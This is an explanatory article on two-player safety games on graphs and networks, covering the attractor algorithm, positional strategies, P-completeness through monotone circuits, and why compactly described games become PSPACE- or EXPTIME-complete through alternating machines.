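# Safety games on graphs and networks, and why deciding them is PSPACE-complete

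## What is a safety game, and what does it mean to solve one?

A safety game is a two-player game in which the defender wins exactly when no bad position ever occurs, and the attacker tries to force one. Solving the game means determining which player can be sure of winning. Computer scientists use safety games to model systems that must run indefinitely without a particular kind of failure. These games are part of the theory of games on graphs, which developed alongside automata theory, logic and the verification of computer systems.

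The operator of a communication network has to keep its working nodes connected indefinitely, with limited means of repair, while nodes fail by accident or attack. She loses as soon as some working nodes can no longer reach each other. *Connectivity Games over Dynamic Networks* (Grüner, Radmacher and Thomas, 2011) models this situation as a game between Destructor, who deletes nodes, and Constructor, who restores them, and studies how hard it is to determine who wins.

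A much smaller network shows the parts of such a game. Two offices, A and B, can communicate only through two relays, x and y, and each relay has a line to both offices. The offices never fail. The attacker moves first; on each turn he deletes one working relay or passes. The defender then restores one deleted relay or passes. She must keep A connected to B forever, and she can do this by restoring each relay he deletes. Both relays are then working at the start of each of his turns, so he can never delete the last working relay.

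Many games of this kind come from verification. The defender is a program, and the attacker is its environment, which is everything the program doesn't control, such as users and other programs. Svozil (2021), in *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms*, mentions the semaphore, a small program that lets only one of many parallel processes into a critical section at a time. A position is bad if two processes are in the critical section at once, and a correct semaphore prevents this whatever the processes do.

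### Positions, plays and strategies

A position is everything that determines how play can continue, including whose turn it is. The game graph has one vertex for each position and an arrow from each position to every position reachable in one move. In the relay game, the working relays can be both, only x, only y, or none, and either player may be about to move, so there are eight positions. The defender moves at some vertices and the attacker at the others. A token usually marks the current vertex, and the player whose turn it is moves it along an arrow. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) requires every vertex to have at least one outgoing arrow, so that play never gets stuck. The relay game meets this requirement because passing is allowed.

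A play is an infinite path $v_0, v_1, v_2, \ldots$ through the game graph. We fix a set $F$ of safe positions. The defender wins the play if $v_n \in F$ for every $n \geq 0$, and the attacker wins otherwise. In the relay game, the two positions in which no relay works are unsafe, and the other six are safe.

A strategy for a player is a function that takes any finite history of play ending on that player's turn and returns the next move. It is a winning strategy from a position $v$ if the player wins every play that starts at $v$ and follows the strategy, whatever the opponent does. The positions from which a player has a winning strategy form that player's winning region.

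A safe position may lie outside the defender's winning region. Suppose only x works and the attacker is about to move. The position is safe because A and B can still communicate, but the attacker deletes x and the defender loses. The defender wins from only four of the six safe positions: the one where both relays work and the attacker moves, and the three where at least one relay works and the defender moves.

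The two players also win in different ways. The attacker wins as soon as a bad position occurs, and nothing that happens afterwards can change that. Giannetti (2024) notes in *Games on Graphs* that finitely many moves are enough to establish that a play has violated a safety condition. The defender wins only if the whole infinite play avoids bad positions, so even after a million safe turns she has not yet won. The attacker has a reachability goal, which is to arrive at least once in a given target set, here the set of bad positions. The defender's safety game and the attacker's reachability game are the same game described from two sides, so an algorithm that solves one also solves the other.

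The word "reachability" can mislead here, because Grüner and colleagues also study a reachability game in which Constructor starts from a disconnected network and tries to connect it, while Destructor tries to stop her. Each player has the same kinds of move as before. Because deleting nodes and restoring them are very different powers, this game differs from the safety game viewed from the other player's side, and results about one do not carry over to the other.

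The players in a safety game take turns and see everything, and from each position exactly one of them has a winning strategy. Theorists call games with this property determined. Two players can never both have winning strategies from the same position, because if each followed their own, both would win the same play. In some games, however, neither player has one. Bertrand and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the players choose at the same moment and every choice can be beaten by another.

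Safety games are much easier to handle because whoever can win one can win it with a positional strategy, meaning one whose choice depends only on the current position and not on the history that led there. "Restore whatever is missing" is an example. On a finite game graph, the defender's positional strategy is a finite list with one move for each of her positions, even though play may never end. Anyone can check the list by erasing her unlisted moves and seeing whether any path from the starting position still leads to a bad one. If no path does, the strategy keeps her safe forever.

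Bertrand and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "solving" a game, which are deciding who wins from a given position, computing both winning regions, and constructing a winning strategy. For safety games, the differences hardly matter when the game graph is given explicitly, because the attractor algorithm computes the regions and positional strategies together. It works backwards from the bad positions and takes time proportional to the number of positions plus the number of moves between them.

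### The board and the graph of positions

That doesn't settle the matter, because people seldom write games down as game graphs. The operator has a plan of her network, which is the board rather than the game graph. Each vertex of the game graph stands for an entire state of the board.

A network of $n$ nodes, each either present or deleted, has $2^n$ possible states, and twice as many positions because a position also records whose turn it is. If the two offices had thirty relays instead of two, the plan would have 32 nodes and 60 lines and fit on a sheet of paper, but the game graph would have 2,147,483,648 vertices. With 300 relays, the number of vertices has 91 digits. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the game graph is therefore fast relative to that graph, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, which makes it impractical for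 large networks.

In some games, the board and the game graph are the same or nearly the same. If only a token's place changes, a board of $n$ vertices gives $n$ positions, or $2n$ if the turn has to be recorded separately. A small rule change can make the game graph much larger than the board. *PSPACE-Completeness. Games* (Minea, 2019) describes the geography game, in which two players take turns extending a path through a directed graph without repeating a vertex, and whoever cannot move loses. There is still only one token, but the visited vertices affect which moves remain, so a position consists of the current vertex and the set of vertices already used. A board of $n$ vertices can then give as many as $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ such combinations.

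A game can be easy to solve even if its graph is huge. The relay game with 300 relays has an astronomical number of positions, but the strategy "restore whatever is missing" obviously wins. The count $2^n$ shows only that one method, listing every position, is slow. To show that every method is likely to be slow, we need an argument from complexity theory.

### Decision problems, reductions and completeness

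A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about infinitely many possible inputs. Formally, it is the set of inputs for which the answer is yes. Grüner and colleagues pose the dynamic safety problem: given a network and a set of rules for Constructor, does she have a strategy that keeps the network connected forever? The difficulty of a problem is how quickly the best algorithm's worst-case time or memory use grows with the length of the input.

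An algorithm's running time is measured against the length of its input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates why this matters with the factorization of whole numbers. Trial division looks for a divisor of $x$ by testing the smaller numbers one after another, so it takes about $x$ steps. But the input is the numeral for $x$, which can be short even when $x$ is huge: sixty binary digits are enough to write a number greater than the age of the universe in seconds. Trial division therefore takes exponential time in the length of the numeral. Similarly, the number of positions in the network game can be exponential in the length of the network's plan, so an algorithm that takes about one step per position can take exponential time in the length of the plan.

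Since proofs that a problem has no fast algorithm are very rare, theorists mostly compare problems. A polynomial-time reduction from problem $X$ to problem $Y$ is a procedure that runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the input length) and translates each input $x$ of $X$ into an input $f(x)$ of $Y$ with the same answer. If $Y$ has a fast algorithm, then so does $X$, because we can translate $x$ into $f(x)$ and run the algorithm for $Y$ on it. So $Y$ is at least as hard as $X$, up to the time the translation takes.

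A standard example translates 3-SAT into independent set. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives such as "$p$ or not-$q$ or $r$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses. Independent set asks whether a graph contains $k$ vertices no two of which share an edge. We draw a triangle for each clause and label its corners with the three alternatives. We then add an edge between any two corners in different triangles that contradict each other, such as $q$ and not-$q$. If there are $m$ clauses, we look for an independent set of $m$ vertices. Any such set must take one corner from each triangle and never two that conflict, so making the chosen alternatives true satisfies every clause. Conversely, a satisfying choice makes at least one corner of each triangle true, and picking one true corner from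 each gives the set. Hardness proofs for games work in the same way, with pieces of board in place of the triangles.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. To prove completeness, one gives an algorithm to show that the problem is in the class and a reduction to show that it is hard. Reductions can be chained, so it is enough to reduce one problem already known to be hard to the new one. The reduction must also be easy to compute compared with the problems it connects, or the solving could be done in the translation. Theorists therefore use polynomial-time reductions even for classes defined by memory. For the two smallest classes below, they use weaker reductions, usually ones that need only logarithmic memory.

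### The classes, from NL to undecidable

NL contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Such a machine may guess, and it answers yes if some series of guesses leads to acceptance. The typical problem is to decide whether a directed graph has a path from one vertex to another. The machine guesses the path step by step and stores only the current vertex and a step count. If the defender never has a choice, solving a safety game on a listed game graph is the same kind of problem, since it only requires checking whether a path leads to a bad position.

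P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, the usual way to formalize "efficiently solvable". It includes the problem of solving a safety game whose positions are all listed.

NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, but finding one seems to require searching through an enormous number of groups. Both 3-SAT and independent set are NP-complete. Whether P equals NP was still open when Fortnow wrote in December 2026, and he believes that they differ. Many researchers had conjectured that 3-SAT with $n$ variables requires time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. A proof from October 2026,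 described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), refuted this with a faster algorithm. The difference between P and NP therefore need not be as wide as those researchers assumed, though the algorithm's running time is still far from polynomial.

PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long the computation takes. Because memory can be reused, an algorithm can try every candidate proof for an NP problem in turn, erasing its work after each, so NP lies inside PSPACE. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that a deterministic machine can do the work of a guessing one with at most the square of its memory, so allowing guesses does not enlarge PSPACE. The standard PSPACE-complete problem is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. This is a logical formula whose variables are set in turn by "there is" and "for all". Minea shows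 that the order matters with a pair of formulas. For truth values, "for all $x$ there is a $y$ that differs from $x$" is true, but "there is an $x$ such that all $y$ differ from it" is false. Such a formula already describes a game, in which one player sets the "there is" variables and tries to make the formula true, and the opponent sets the others.

EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time $2^{p(n)}$, where $p$ is a polynomial and $n$ is the input length. It contains PSPACE because a polynomial amount of memory has only exponentially many possible states, and a computation that halts never repeats a state. The direct way to solve a safety game on a network with a fixed set of nodes is to write out every position and then run the attractor algorithm, which also takes exponential time.

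Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, because no algorithm solves them on every input, however much time and memory it has. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. A safety game with finitely many positions is always decidable, but if the defender may add new nodes to the network without limit, the game has infinitely many positions and is no longer guaranteed to be decidable.

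Apart from the undecidable problems, the classes form a chain:

$$\text{NL} \subseteq \text{P} \subseteq \text{NP} \subseteq \text{PSPACE} \subseteq \text{EXPTIME}$$

The hierarchy theorems of the 1960s show that a machine with sufficiently more time or memory can solve more problems. They imply that P differs from EXPTIME and, together with Savitch's theorem, that NL differs from PSPACE. So at least one of the three inclusions from P to EXPTIME must be strict, and at least one of the three from NL to PSPACE, but nobody has proved that any particular one is. Because P differs from EXPTIME, an EXPTIME-complete game has no polynomial-time algorithm. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete game would make P, NP and PSPACE the same class, which hardly anyone expects but nobody has ruled out.

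## How is a safety game solved when every position is written down?

When every position and move is listed, the attractor algorithm solves a safety game by finding all the positions from which the attacker can force play into a bad position. This set is called the attacker's attractor, and the defender wins from every position outside it. In the introduction to *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time version of the algorithm the most fundamental result in the book.

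### Computing the attractor

The algorithm starts with the set of bad positions and enlarges it by two rules:

- It adds an attacker position if at least one edge from there leads into the set, because he can choose that edge.
- It adds a defender position if every edge from there leads into the set, because she has no way around it.

It stops when neither rule adds anything. Write $V_A$ for the attacker's positions, $V_D$ for the defender's, and $X_0$ for the set of bad positions. Each stage then computes

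$$X_{i+1} = X_i \cup \{v \in V_A : \text{some edge from } v \text{ leads into } X_i\} \cup \{v \in V_D : \text{every edge from } v \text{ leads into } X_i\}.$$

Every stage except the last adds at least one position, so if a game has $n$ positions and at least one is bad, at most $n-1$ stages add positions. The rank of a position is the number of the stage at which it joins the set, with bad positions having rank 0.

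Here is a game with five positions, of which only position 5 is bad.

| Position | Who moves | Where the edges lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | defender | 2, 3 |
| 2 | attacker | 1, 4 |
| 3 | defender | 1, 5 |
| 4 | attacker | 1, 5 |
| 5 (bad) | nobody has a choice | 5 |

The defender can move from 1 to 3 and then has to move again, so the turns don't strictly alternate. This is harmless, since an extra attacker position with a single outgoing edge could go between any two consecutive defender moves.

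The set starts as $\{5\}$. The attacker can move from 4 to 5, so 4 joins at stage 1. Position 3 also has an edge to 5, but it is the defender's turn at 3 and the defender can go to 1 instead, so 3 stays out. At stage 2, position 2 joins because the attacker can move from there to 4. Nothing joins at stage 3 because the defender can still move from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 1. The attractor is $\{2, 4, 5\}$, and the defender survives from 1 or 3 by cycling between them.

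If the edge from 3 to 1 is removed, the only move from 3 leads to 5, so 3 and 4 both join the set at stage 1. Position 2 follows at stage 2. By then both edges from 1 lead into the set, so 1 joins at stage 3. The defender now loses from every position, including 1, whose own edges have not changed.

### Counting the exits

A direct implementation rechecks every edge at each stage. With $n$ positions and $m$ edges, this can take time proportional to $nm$. Grädel (2016), in *Logic and Games*, gives a faster method that follows each edge backwards at most once.

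The algorithm first lists, for each position, the edges that lead into it. It also gives each defender position a counter, which starts at the number of edges leading out and tracks how many exits she still has. Whenever a position $v$ joins the set, the algorithm goes through the edges into $v$, ignoring those from positions that have already joined. If an edge comes from an attacker position, that position joins. If it comes from a defender position, the algorithm lowers that position's counter by one, and the position joins when the counter reaches zero.

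In the original five-position game, the counters at 1 and 3 both start at 2. Edges lead into 5 from 3, 4 and 5 itself, so the counter at 3 drops to 1 and position 4 joins. The only edge into 4 comes from 2, so 2 joins as well. The only edge into 2 comes from 1, so the counter at 1 drops to 1. No new positions are left to process, so the algorithm stops after following five of the nine edges. Positions 1 and 3 each have one exit left, and these two exits form the cycle that keeps the defender safe.

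Each position joins at most once, so the algorithm follows each edge at most once. The total time is $O(n+m)$, meaning at most a constant times $n+m$. Every position has an outgoing edge, so $n \leq m$ and the bound simplifies to $O(m)$. Bertrand and colleagues point out that this bound counts changing a counter as a single step. On a Turing machine, which handles numbers digit by digit, the time increases by a logarithmic factor.

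Giannetti also describes the computation from the defender's side. It starts with all the safe positions and repeatedly discards those from which the defender cannot guarantee that the next position is also in the set. In the original example, the set shrinks from $\{1,2,3,4\}$ to $\{1,2,3\}$ and then to $\{1,3\}$.

The linear-time bound is also used to solve harder games. In *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games*, Colcombet, Fijalkow and colleagues (2021) call the bound folklore and apply it as the last step. One example is the parity game, in which each move carries a number and the winner depends on which numbers occur infinitely often. They translate it into a larger safety game and solve that.

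### Why the algorithm is correct

Let $X$ be the set at the end of the computation. The proof must show that the attacker wins from every position in $X$ and the defender wins from every position outside it.

Suppose play is at a position in $X$ with rank $k+1$. If the attacker moves there, he takes an edge to a position of rank $k$ or less, which must exist because the position joined at stage $k+1$. If the defender moves there, all her edges lead to positions of rank $k$ or less. The rank therefore falls with every move until play reaches rank 0, which is a bad position.

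Suppose play is at a position outside $X$. If it is the defender's turn, at least one edge leads to another position outside $X$, since otherwise the current position would be in $X$. She takes such an edge. If it is the attacker's turn, none of his edges leads into $X$, for the same reason. Play therefore stays outside $X$ forever. All the bad positions are in $X$, so play never reaches one.

This proves that safety games on finite graphs are determined, since every position is either in $X$ or outside it. In the proof, each player has a single positional strategy that wins from every position in their winning region.

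The defender has more freedom than the attacker. She may take any edge that stays outside $X$, and may choose differently each time. The attacker can't win merely by staying inside $X$. In the game without the edge from 3 to 1, every position is in $X$. But if he always moves from 2 to 1, the defender can always move back to 2, and play alternates between 1 and 2 forever. To win, he has to lower the rank by moving from 2 to 4.

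Ranks also limit how long the attacker needs to win. If he can force a win in a game with $n$ positions, he can do so within $n-1$ moves. So if the defender has a strategy that keeps her safe for $n-1$ moves, she also has one that keeps her safe forever.

With infinitely many positions, there may be no such limit. Suppose the defender first names any whole number $k$, and play then takes $k$ forced steps to a bad position. She is certain to lose, but can delay the loss as long as she likes. Her starting position joins the attractor only after all the finite stages, because for every $k$ she has an edge to a position of rank $k$. As Bertrand and colleagues explain, the stages must then continue past the whole numbers into the infinite ordinals, though both players still have positional strategies.

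### Circuits and P-completeness

Grädel states that deciding who wins a safety game is P-complete when every position is written down, so every problem in P reduces to it using only logarithmic memory. The reason is the game's connection with circuits.

A monotone circuit has inputs set to 0 or 1 and only OR and AND gates. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 if all of them are. The circuit value problem is to decide whether the final gate outputs 1.

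The circuit becomes a safety game whose positions are its gates and inputs. Play starts at the final gate and moves from each gate to one of the gates or inputs that feed it. The defender chooses at OR gates and the attacker at AND gates. Inputs set to 0 are bad positions, and every input has an edge to itself so that play can continue.

The attractor then consists of exactly the gates and inputs with value 0. An AND gate has value 0 if some input to it is 0, which matches the rule for attacker positions. An OR gate has value 0 if all its inputs are 0, which matches the rule for defender positions. So the defender wins exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Take the circuit "($a$ or $b$) and $c$" with $a=0$ and $b=c=1$. If the attacker moves to $c$, he reaches a safe input. If he moves to the OR gate, the defender moves to $b$, which is also safe. If $c$ were 0 instead, the attacker would move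 to $c$ and win.

The circuit value problem is P-complete because a circuit can reproduce any polynomial-time computation. The computation can be laid out as a grid, with a row for each time step and a column for each memory cell. Each cell's contents depend only on three cells in the previous row, the same cell and its two neighbours, so a small fixed circuit can compute them. Polynomially many copies of this circuit fill the grid. To avoid NOT gates, the circuit carries each value on one wire and its opposite on another, and swaps the two wires to negate the value.

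A game can also be turned into a circuit, even if its graph contains cycles. The circuit has one layer for each stage of the attractor computation, and each layer has one gate for each position. Here a gate outputs 1 if its position has joined the set, so attacker positions become OR gates and defender positions become AND gates. Bad positions have the value 1 in every layer. *Lecture 14*, a set of slides from the University of Massachusetts, uses this conversion to prove that evaluating monotone circuits is P-complete, starting from the P-completeness of the game, which it calls reachability in alternating graphs.

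Grädel gives another equivalent problem, the satisfiability of Horn formulas. A Horn formula consists of rules such as "if $p$ and $q$ hold, then $r$ holds". For an attacker position $u$ with an edge to $v$, the rule is "if $v$ is lost, then $u$ is lost". For a defender position $u$ with edges to $v_1, \ldots, v_m$, the rule is "if $v_1, \ldots, v_m$ are all lost, then $u$ is lost". Starting from the bad positions and applying the rules until they give no new lost positions yields the attractor.

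The linear-time algorithm solves these games quickly, but their P-completeness suggests that using many processors in parallel cannot speed up the computation dramatically, and that logarithmic memory is not enough to solve them. If a nondeterministic machine with logarithmic memory could solve these games, NL would equal P, which most theorists doubt.

### Games in which only one player has choices

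The problem becomes NL-complete if one of the players never has a choice. Austin, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Explorability Games*, list reachability on ordinary graphs as NL-complete with one player and P-complete with two.

If only the attacker has choices, he wins exactly when some path leads to a bad position. A guessing machine can check this with logarithmic memory, so the problem is in NL. Deciding whether the defender wins means checking that no such path exists. This is also in NL, because Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved independently in the 1980s that the complement of every problem in NL is also in NL. If only the defender has choices, she needs an infinite path through safe positions. On a finite graph, such a path exists exactly when she can safely reach some position and then safely return to it. The machine guesses that position, a path to it and a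 path back.

The hardness proof starts from any guessing machine with logarithmic memory. The machine's configuration at any moment consists of its internal state, the contents of its memory and the places where it is reading and writing. Such a machine has only polynomially many configurations, so a reduction can list them all as positions and draw an edge for each possible step. If the accepting configurations are the bad positions, the attacker can reach a bad position exactly when the machine can accept.

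Guessing a path does not work when a second player also makes choices. At each position where the opponent chooses, the machine has to check every outgoing edge, and it must store its place so that it can return and check the next one. These choices can be nested as deeply as the game has positions, and logarithmic memory cannot hold all the places to return to.

### When the history matters

Positional strategies are enough because a safety game forbids positions. If the rules forbid certain histories instead, the defender may need memory. In *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later*, Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn (2024) give each edge a colour and forbid certain finite sequences of colours. In their smallest example, the colours $a$ and $b$ must not both occur. The attacker first chooses an edge coloured $a$ or $b$. Both edges lead to the same position, where the defender also chooses between $a$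 and $b$. She has to repeat his colour, but the position is the same whichever he chose, so she needs two memory states, one for each colour.

The exact number of memory states depends on which continuations remain allowed. Let $W$ be the set of allowed infinite colour sequences. After a finite sequence $w$, the allowed continuations form the set

$$w^{-1}W = \{\rho : w\rho \in W\},$$

which is the left quotient of $W$ by $w$. Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn prove that the number of memory states the defender needs in the worst case is the size of the largest collection of non-empty left quotients in which none contains another. This holds for all games in which every position has finitely many outgoing edges. It also holds without that restriction if every chain of left quotients, ordered by inclusion, has a smallest member, as it does whenever there are only finitely many quotients.

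A strategy that is safe for one set of continuations is also safe for any larger set containing it. At each position, the defender therefore only needs to distinguish the smallest quotients from which she can still win, and none of these contains another. In the example, the quotients after $a$ and after $b$ are "no $b$ from now on" and "no $a$ from now on". Neither contains the other, so she needs two states. If she only has to keep a stock of fuel from falling below zero, there are infinitely many quotients, but one state is enough because more fuel allows everything that less fuel does. She can therefore play positionally on graphs with finitely many edges at each position.

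The restriction on outgoing edges matters. Suppose the attacker names a number and the defender must name one at least as large. The largest such collection has three members, but if the defender chooses from infinitely many edges at a single position, no finite memory is enough. A finite memory would limit her to finitely many answers, and the attacker could name a number larger than all of them.

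A larger game graph, in which each position also records the current left quotient, can always replace memory. The rule about histories then becomes a set of bad positions again, and the attractor algorithm applies. But the graph may become enormous. If there are $k$ colours and the defender must keep at least one from ever occurring, she needs $\binom{k}{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor}$ memory states in the worst case, which is 252 for ten colours. The larger graph can have up to $2^k - 1$ copies of each original position, not counting those where the defender has already lost. For thirty colours, that is more than a billion. The attacker must make every colour occur, which is a kind of generalized reachability game. Austin and colleagues list deciding such games as PSPACE-complete even when the original graph is written out in full.

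## Why can a compact description make the problem PSPACE-complete?

A compact description gives the rules of a game instead of listing its positions, of which there may be exponentially many. Running the attractor algorithm on the full list can therefore take exponential time and memory. In some games, an algorithm can find the winner using only polynomial memory, without storing the whole list, so the problem is in PSPACE. If the rules can also simulate every computation that uses polynomial memory, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

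### Writing out the positions

Let $n$ be the length of the description. We assume that each position fits into $p(n)$ bits for some polynomial $p$, and that a polynomial-time procedure can check which moves are legal and which positions are bad. The plan of a network meets these conditions, since a position needs only one bit per node and one more to record whose turn it is.

Designers of hardware controllers use circuits as compact descriptions. The circuit has latches, memory cells that hold one bit each. In every round, the environment sets some of the inputs and the controller sets the others. The circuit then computes the new contents of the latches and signals whether an error has occurred. *AbsSynthe* (2014) treats this as a safety game with one state for each possible content of the latches, so a circuit with 50 latches gives a game with $2^{50}$ states, more than a quadrillion.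 *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) explains that a positional strategy for the controller can be another circuit, which computes each move from the latches, so the strategy need not list a move for every state.

In general, there are at most $2^{p(n)}$ positions and $2^{2p(n)}$ moves. Writing them all out and running the attractor algorithm takes exponential time, so every safety game with a compact description is in EXPTIME. The algorithm also has to record which positions have joined the attractor. At one bit per state, this record would take about 141 terabytes for the circuit with 50 latches. An algorithm limited to polynomial memory cannot keep such a record, so it has to work out the winner another way.

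### Short attacks and depth-first search

Suppose that whenever the attacker can win, he can force a bad position within $q(n)$ moves, counting both players' moves, where $q$ is a polynomial. Write $\text{Attack}(v,k)$ for the statement that he can force a bad position from $v$ within $k$ moves. A recursive procedure can evaluate it:

- If $v$ is bad, the statement is true.
- If $v$ is not bad and $k=0$, it is false.
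- If the attacker moves at $v$, it is true when $\text{Attack}(w,k-1)$ is true for at least one position $w$ he can move to.
- If the defender moves at $v$, it is true when $\text{Attack}(w,k-1)$ is true for every position $w$ she can move to.

The attacker wins from the starting position $s$ exactly when $\text{Attack}(s,q(n))$ is true.

The possible continuations from $s$ form a game tree, which the procedure searches depth first. It follows one branch to the end, then goes back to the last position with an untried move and tries that move. It only has to store the current branch, which has at most $q(n)+1$ positions, and the moves it has tried at each position. This takes roughly $q(n) \cdot p(n)$ bits, which is polynomial. Minea uses the same recursion to evaluate quantified Boolean formulas, storing one truth value for each variable.

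The search can take an enormous amount of time. With 50 possible moves at each position and attacks of up to 100 moves, the tree can have $50^{100}$ branches, a number with 170 digits. However, the current branch never has more than 101 positions. Unlike the attractor algorithm, the search doesn't store earlier results, so it may evaluate the same position again when a different series of moves leads to it.

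The bound $q(n)$ limits how many moves an attacker needs to force a win. The defender may survive forever, but the search can still stop after $q(n)$ moves, because an attacker who can force a win can do so within that many moves. The general bound of $N-1$ moves for a game with $N$ positions doesn't help, because $N$ can be exponential and a branch that long would not fit into polynomial memory. A polynomial bound therefore has to come from the rules of the particular game. In the geography game, the bound is obvious because the path cannot repeat a vertex. The polynomial-space algorithm for the network game relies on a less obvious bound.

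Chess on an $n \times n$ board shows how the complexity of a game can depend on the length of an attack. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2020) reviews the known results on whether a player can force a win within $k$ moves. The problem is solvable in polynomial time if $k$ is a constant, PSPACE-complete if $k$ is polynomial in $n$, and EXPTIME-complete if $k$ is exponential or there is no limit.

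### Long play in which only one player has choices

A game can also be in PSPACE when attacks take exponentially many moves, provided that only one player has real choices. If that player is the attacker, a guessing machine can search for a path to a bad position as it does on a listed graph. It stores only the current position and a move count of at most $2^{p(n)}$, which fit into polynomial memory even though the whole path would not.

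Savitch's theorem then eliminates the guessing. To check whether play can get from $u$ to $v$ within $2^i$ moves, a deterministic algorithm tries every position $w$ as a halfway point. For each $w$, it checks whether play can get from $u$ to $w$ within $2^{i-1}$ moves, then reuses the same memory to check from $w$ to $v$. It splits each half in the same way until only single moves remain. At any time, it stores one halfway point for each of at most $p(n)$ levels, so it needs about $p(n)^2$ bits. For a path of $2^{50}$ moves, it stores about 50 positions instead of all the positions on the path, which number more than a quadrillion.

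If only the defender has choices, the machine looks for a path to a cycle of safe positions instead, and Savitch's theorem applies again.

Halving the path doesn't work when both players have real choices, because the position after half the moves depends on what the opponent does. The attacker would have to name a set of possible halfway positions in advance instead of a single one, and this set may be exponentially large.

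In a helpmate problem, White and Black cooperate to get Black checkmated, so they act as a single player. Brunner and colleagues show that the problem is in PSPACE with an algorithm that guesses the moves and stores only the current board. They prove PSPACE-hardness by building a sliding puzzle out of chess pieces. White solves the puzzle by moving long lines of bishops one square at a time, while Black can only move a trapped bishop back and forth. The problem is probably not in NP, because a solution may be too long to write down. Brunner and colleagues cite an example by Yaroslav Shitov of two legal positions that are exponentially many moves apart.

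### Alternating machines

In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer extended guessing machines to alternating machines, which divide the choices between two opposed players. In an existential state, the player who wants acceptance chooses the next step, so at least one possible step must lead to acceptance. In a universal state, the opponent chooses, so every possible step must lead to acceptance. Their definition also allows states that reverse the result, but they show that these add no power.

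The computation of such a machine is a safety game. Its positions are the machine's configurations, and the accepting configurations are the bad positions. The attacker tries to make the machine accept, and the defender tries to prevent it. If the computation never ends, the machine does not accept, so the defender wins.

Chandra and colleagues proved two equations that explain why so many games are complete for PSPACE or EXPTIME:

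$$\text{APTIME} = \text{PSPACE}, \qquad \text{APSPACE} = \text{EXPTIME}.$$

APTIME contains the problems that alternating machines can solve in polynomial time, and APSPACE contains those they can solve with polynomial memory.

The proof of one half of the first equation, that APTIME lies inside PSPACE, uses depth-first search. Chandra and colleagues reduce the memory further by storing only the current configuration and the list of choices that led to it. The machine can then backtrack through the tree by replaying those choices from the start.

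The other half requires a short game that settles whether a much longer computation accepts. A machine with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, too many for the players to go through one by one. So the first player, who wants acceptance, names a final accepting configuration and the configuration halfway there. The opponent picks one of the two halves to challenge, and the first player names its midpoint. They continue until only one step remains, which the alternating machine can check directly. If the original machine accepts, the first player can always name true midpoints. If it doesn't, at least one half of the claim is false whichever midpoint the first player names, and the opponent can keep choosing a false half. Each round halves the number of steps, so polynomially many rounds are enough.

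The rules of a polynomial-time alternating machine, together with its input, are a compact description of a game with short attacks. Every problem in PSPACE therefore reduces to a game of this kind, which is where the PSPACE-hardness comes from. To prove that a particular game is PSPACE-hard, one has to show that its rules can express such games.

An alternating machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations. An ordinary machine can list them all and label them with the attractor algorithm in exponential time, so APSPACE lies inside EXPTIME.

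To prove the converse, Chandra and colleagues lay out an exponentially long computation on the same kind of grid as in the circuit proof for listed games. The player who wants acceptance names a cell containing the accepting state and the four symbols in the previous row that determine its contents. The opponent picks one of the four to challenge, and they continue backwards to the first row, where they can check the last claim against the input. The alternating machine only has to remember a row number, a column number and a symbol, and the numbers have only polynomially many digits even though the grid is exponentially large.

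Safety games with compact descriptions are therefore EXPTIME-complete in general. A proof that a particular family of them is in PSPACE has to use some feature of that family's rules that makes the games easier.

The corresponding equation for logarithmic memory is $\text{ALOGSPACE} = \text{P}$, which matches the result for listed games. An alternating machine can play a listed game while storing only the number of the current position, which takes logarithmic memory.

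### The natural class of each kind of game

The table gives the usual complexity class for each kind of game. The last column gives a board game or puzzle that is complete for the compact class when played on boards of any size.

| Who has choices | Moves needed to win | Positions listed | Compact description | Example with a compact description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player | Polynomially many | NL | NP | Peg Solitaire |
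| One player | Possibly exponentially many | NL | PSPACE | Sliding-block puzzles |
| Both players | Polynomially many | P | PSPACE | Hex |
| Both players | Possibly exponentially many | P | EXPTIME | Chess |

The number of moves does not affect the complexity classes of games whose positions are all listed, because an attack never needs more moves than there are listed positions. If the game has a compact description and a single player who can win in polynomially many moves, a nondeterministic machine can guess the whole solution and check it in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

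The examples and the classes for compact descriptions agree with the table in Demaine and Hearn's *Constraint Logic* for their family of games. Constraint Logic is played on a graph whose directed edges each have weight 1 or 2. Each vertex requires a minimum total weight of incoming edges. A move reverses one edge, as long as every vertex keeps its minimum, and the aim is to reverse a target edge. In the two-player version, each player controls some of the edges and has their own target edge.

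Vertices can work like logic gates. Suppose a vertex requires an incoming weight of 2 and has two edges of weight 1 and one of weight 2. The heavy edge can point outwards only if both light edges point inwards, as in an AND gate. If all three edges have weight 2, one can point outwards as long as at least one of the others points inwards, as in an OR gate. A board game can often be proved hard by building these two vertices out of its pieces and connecting them. Demaine and Hearn use this method to give a short proof that sliding-block puzzles are PSPACE-complete, which had been an open question for about 40 years.

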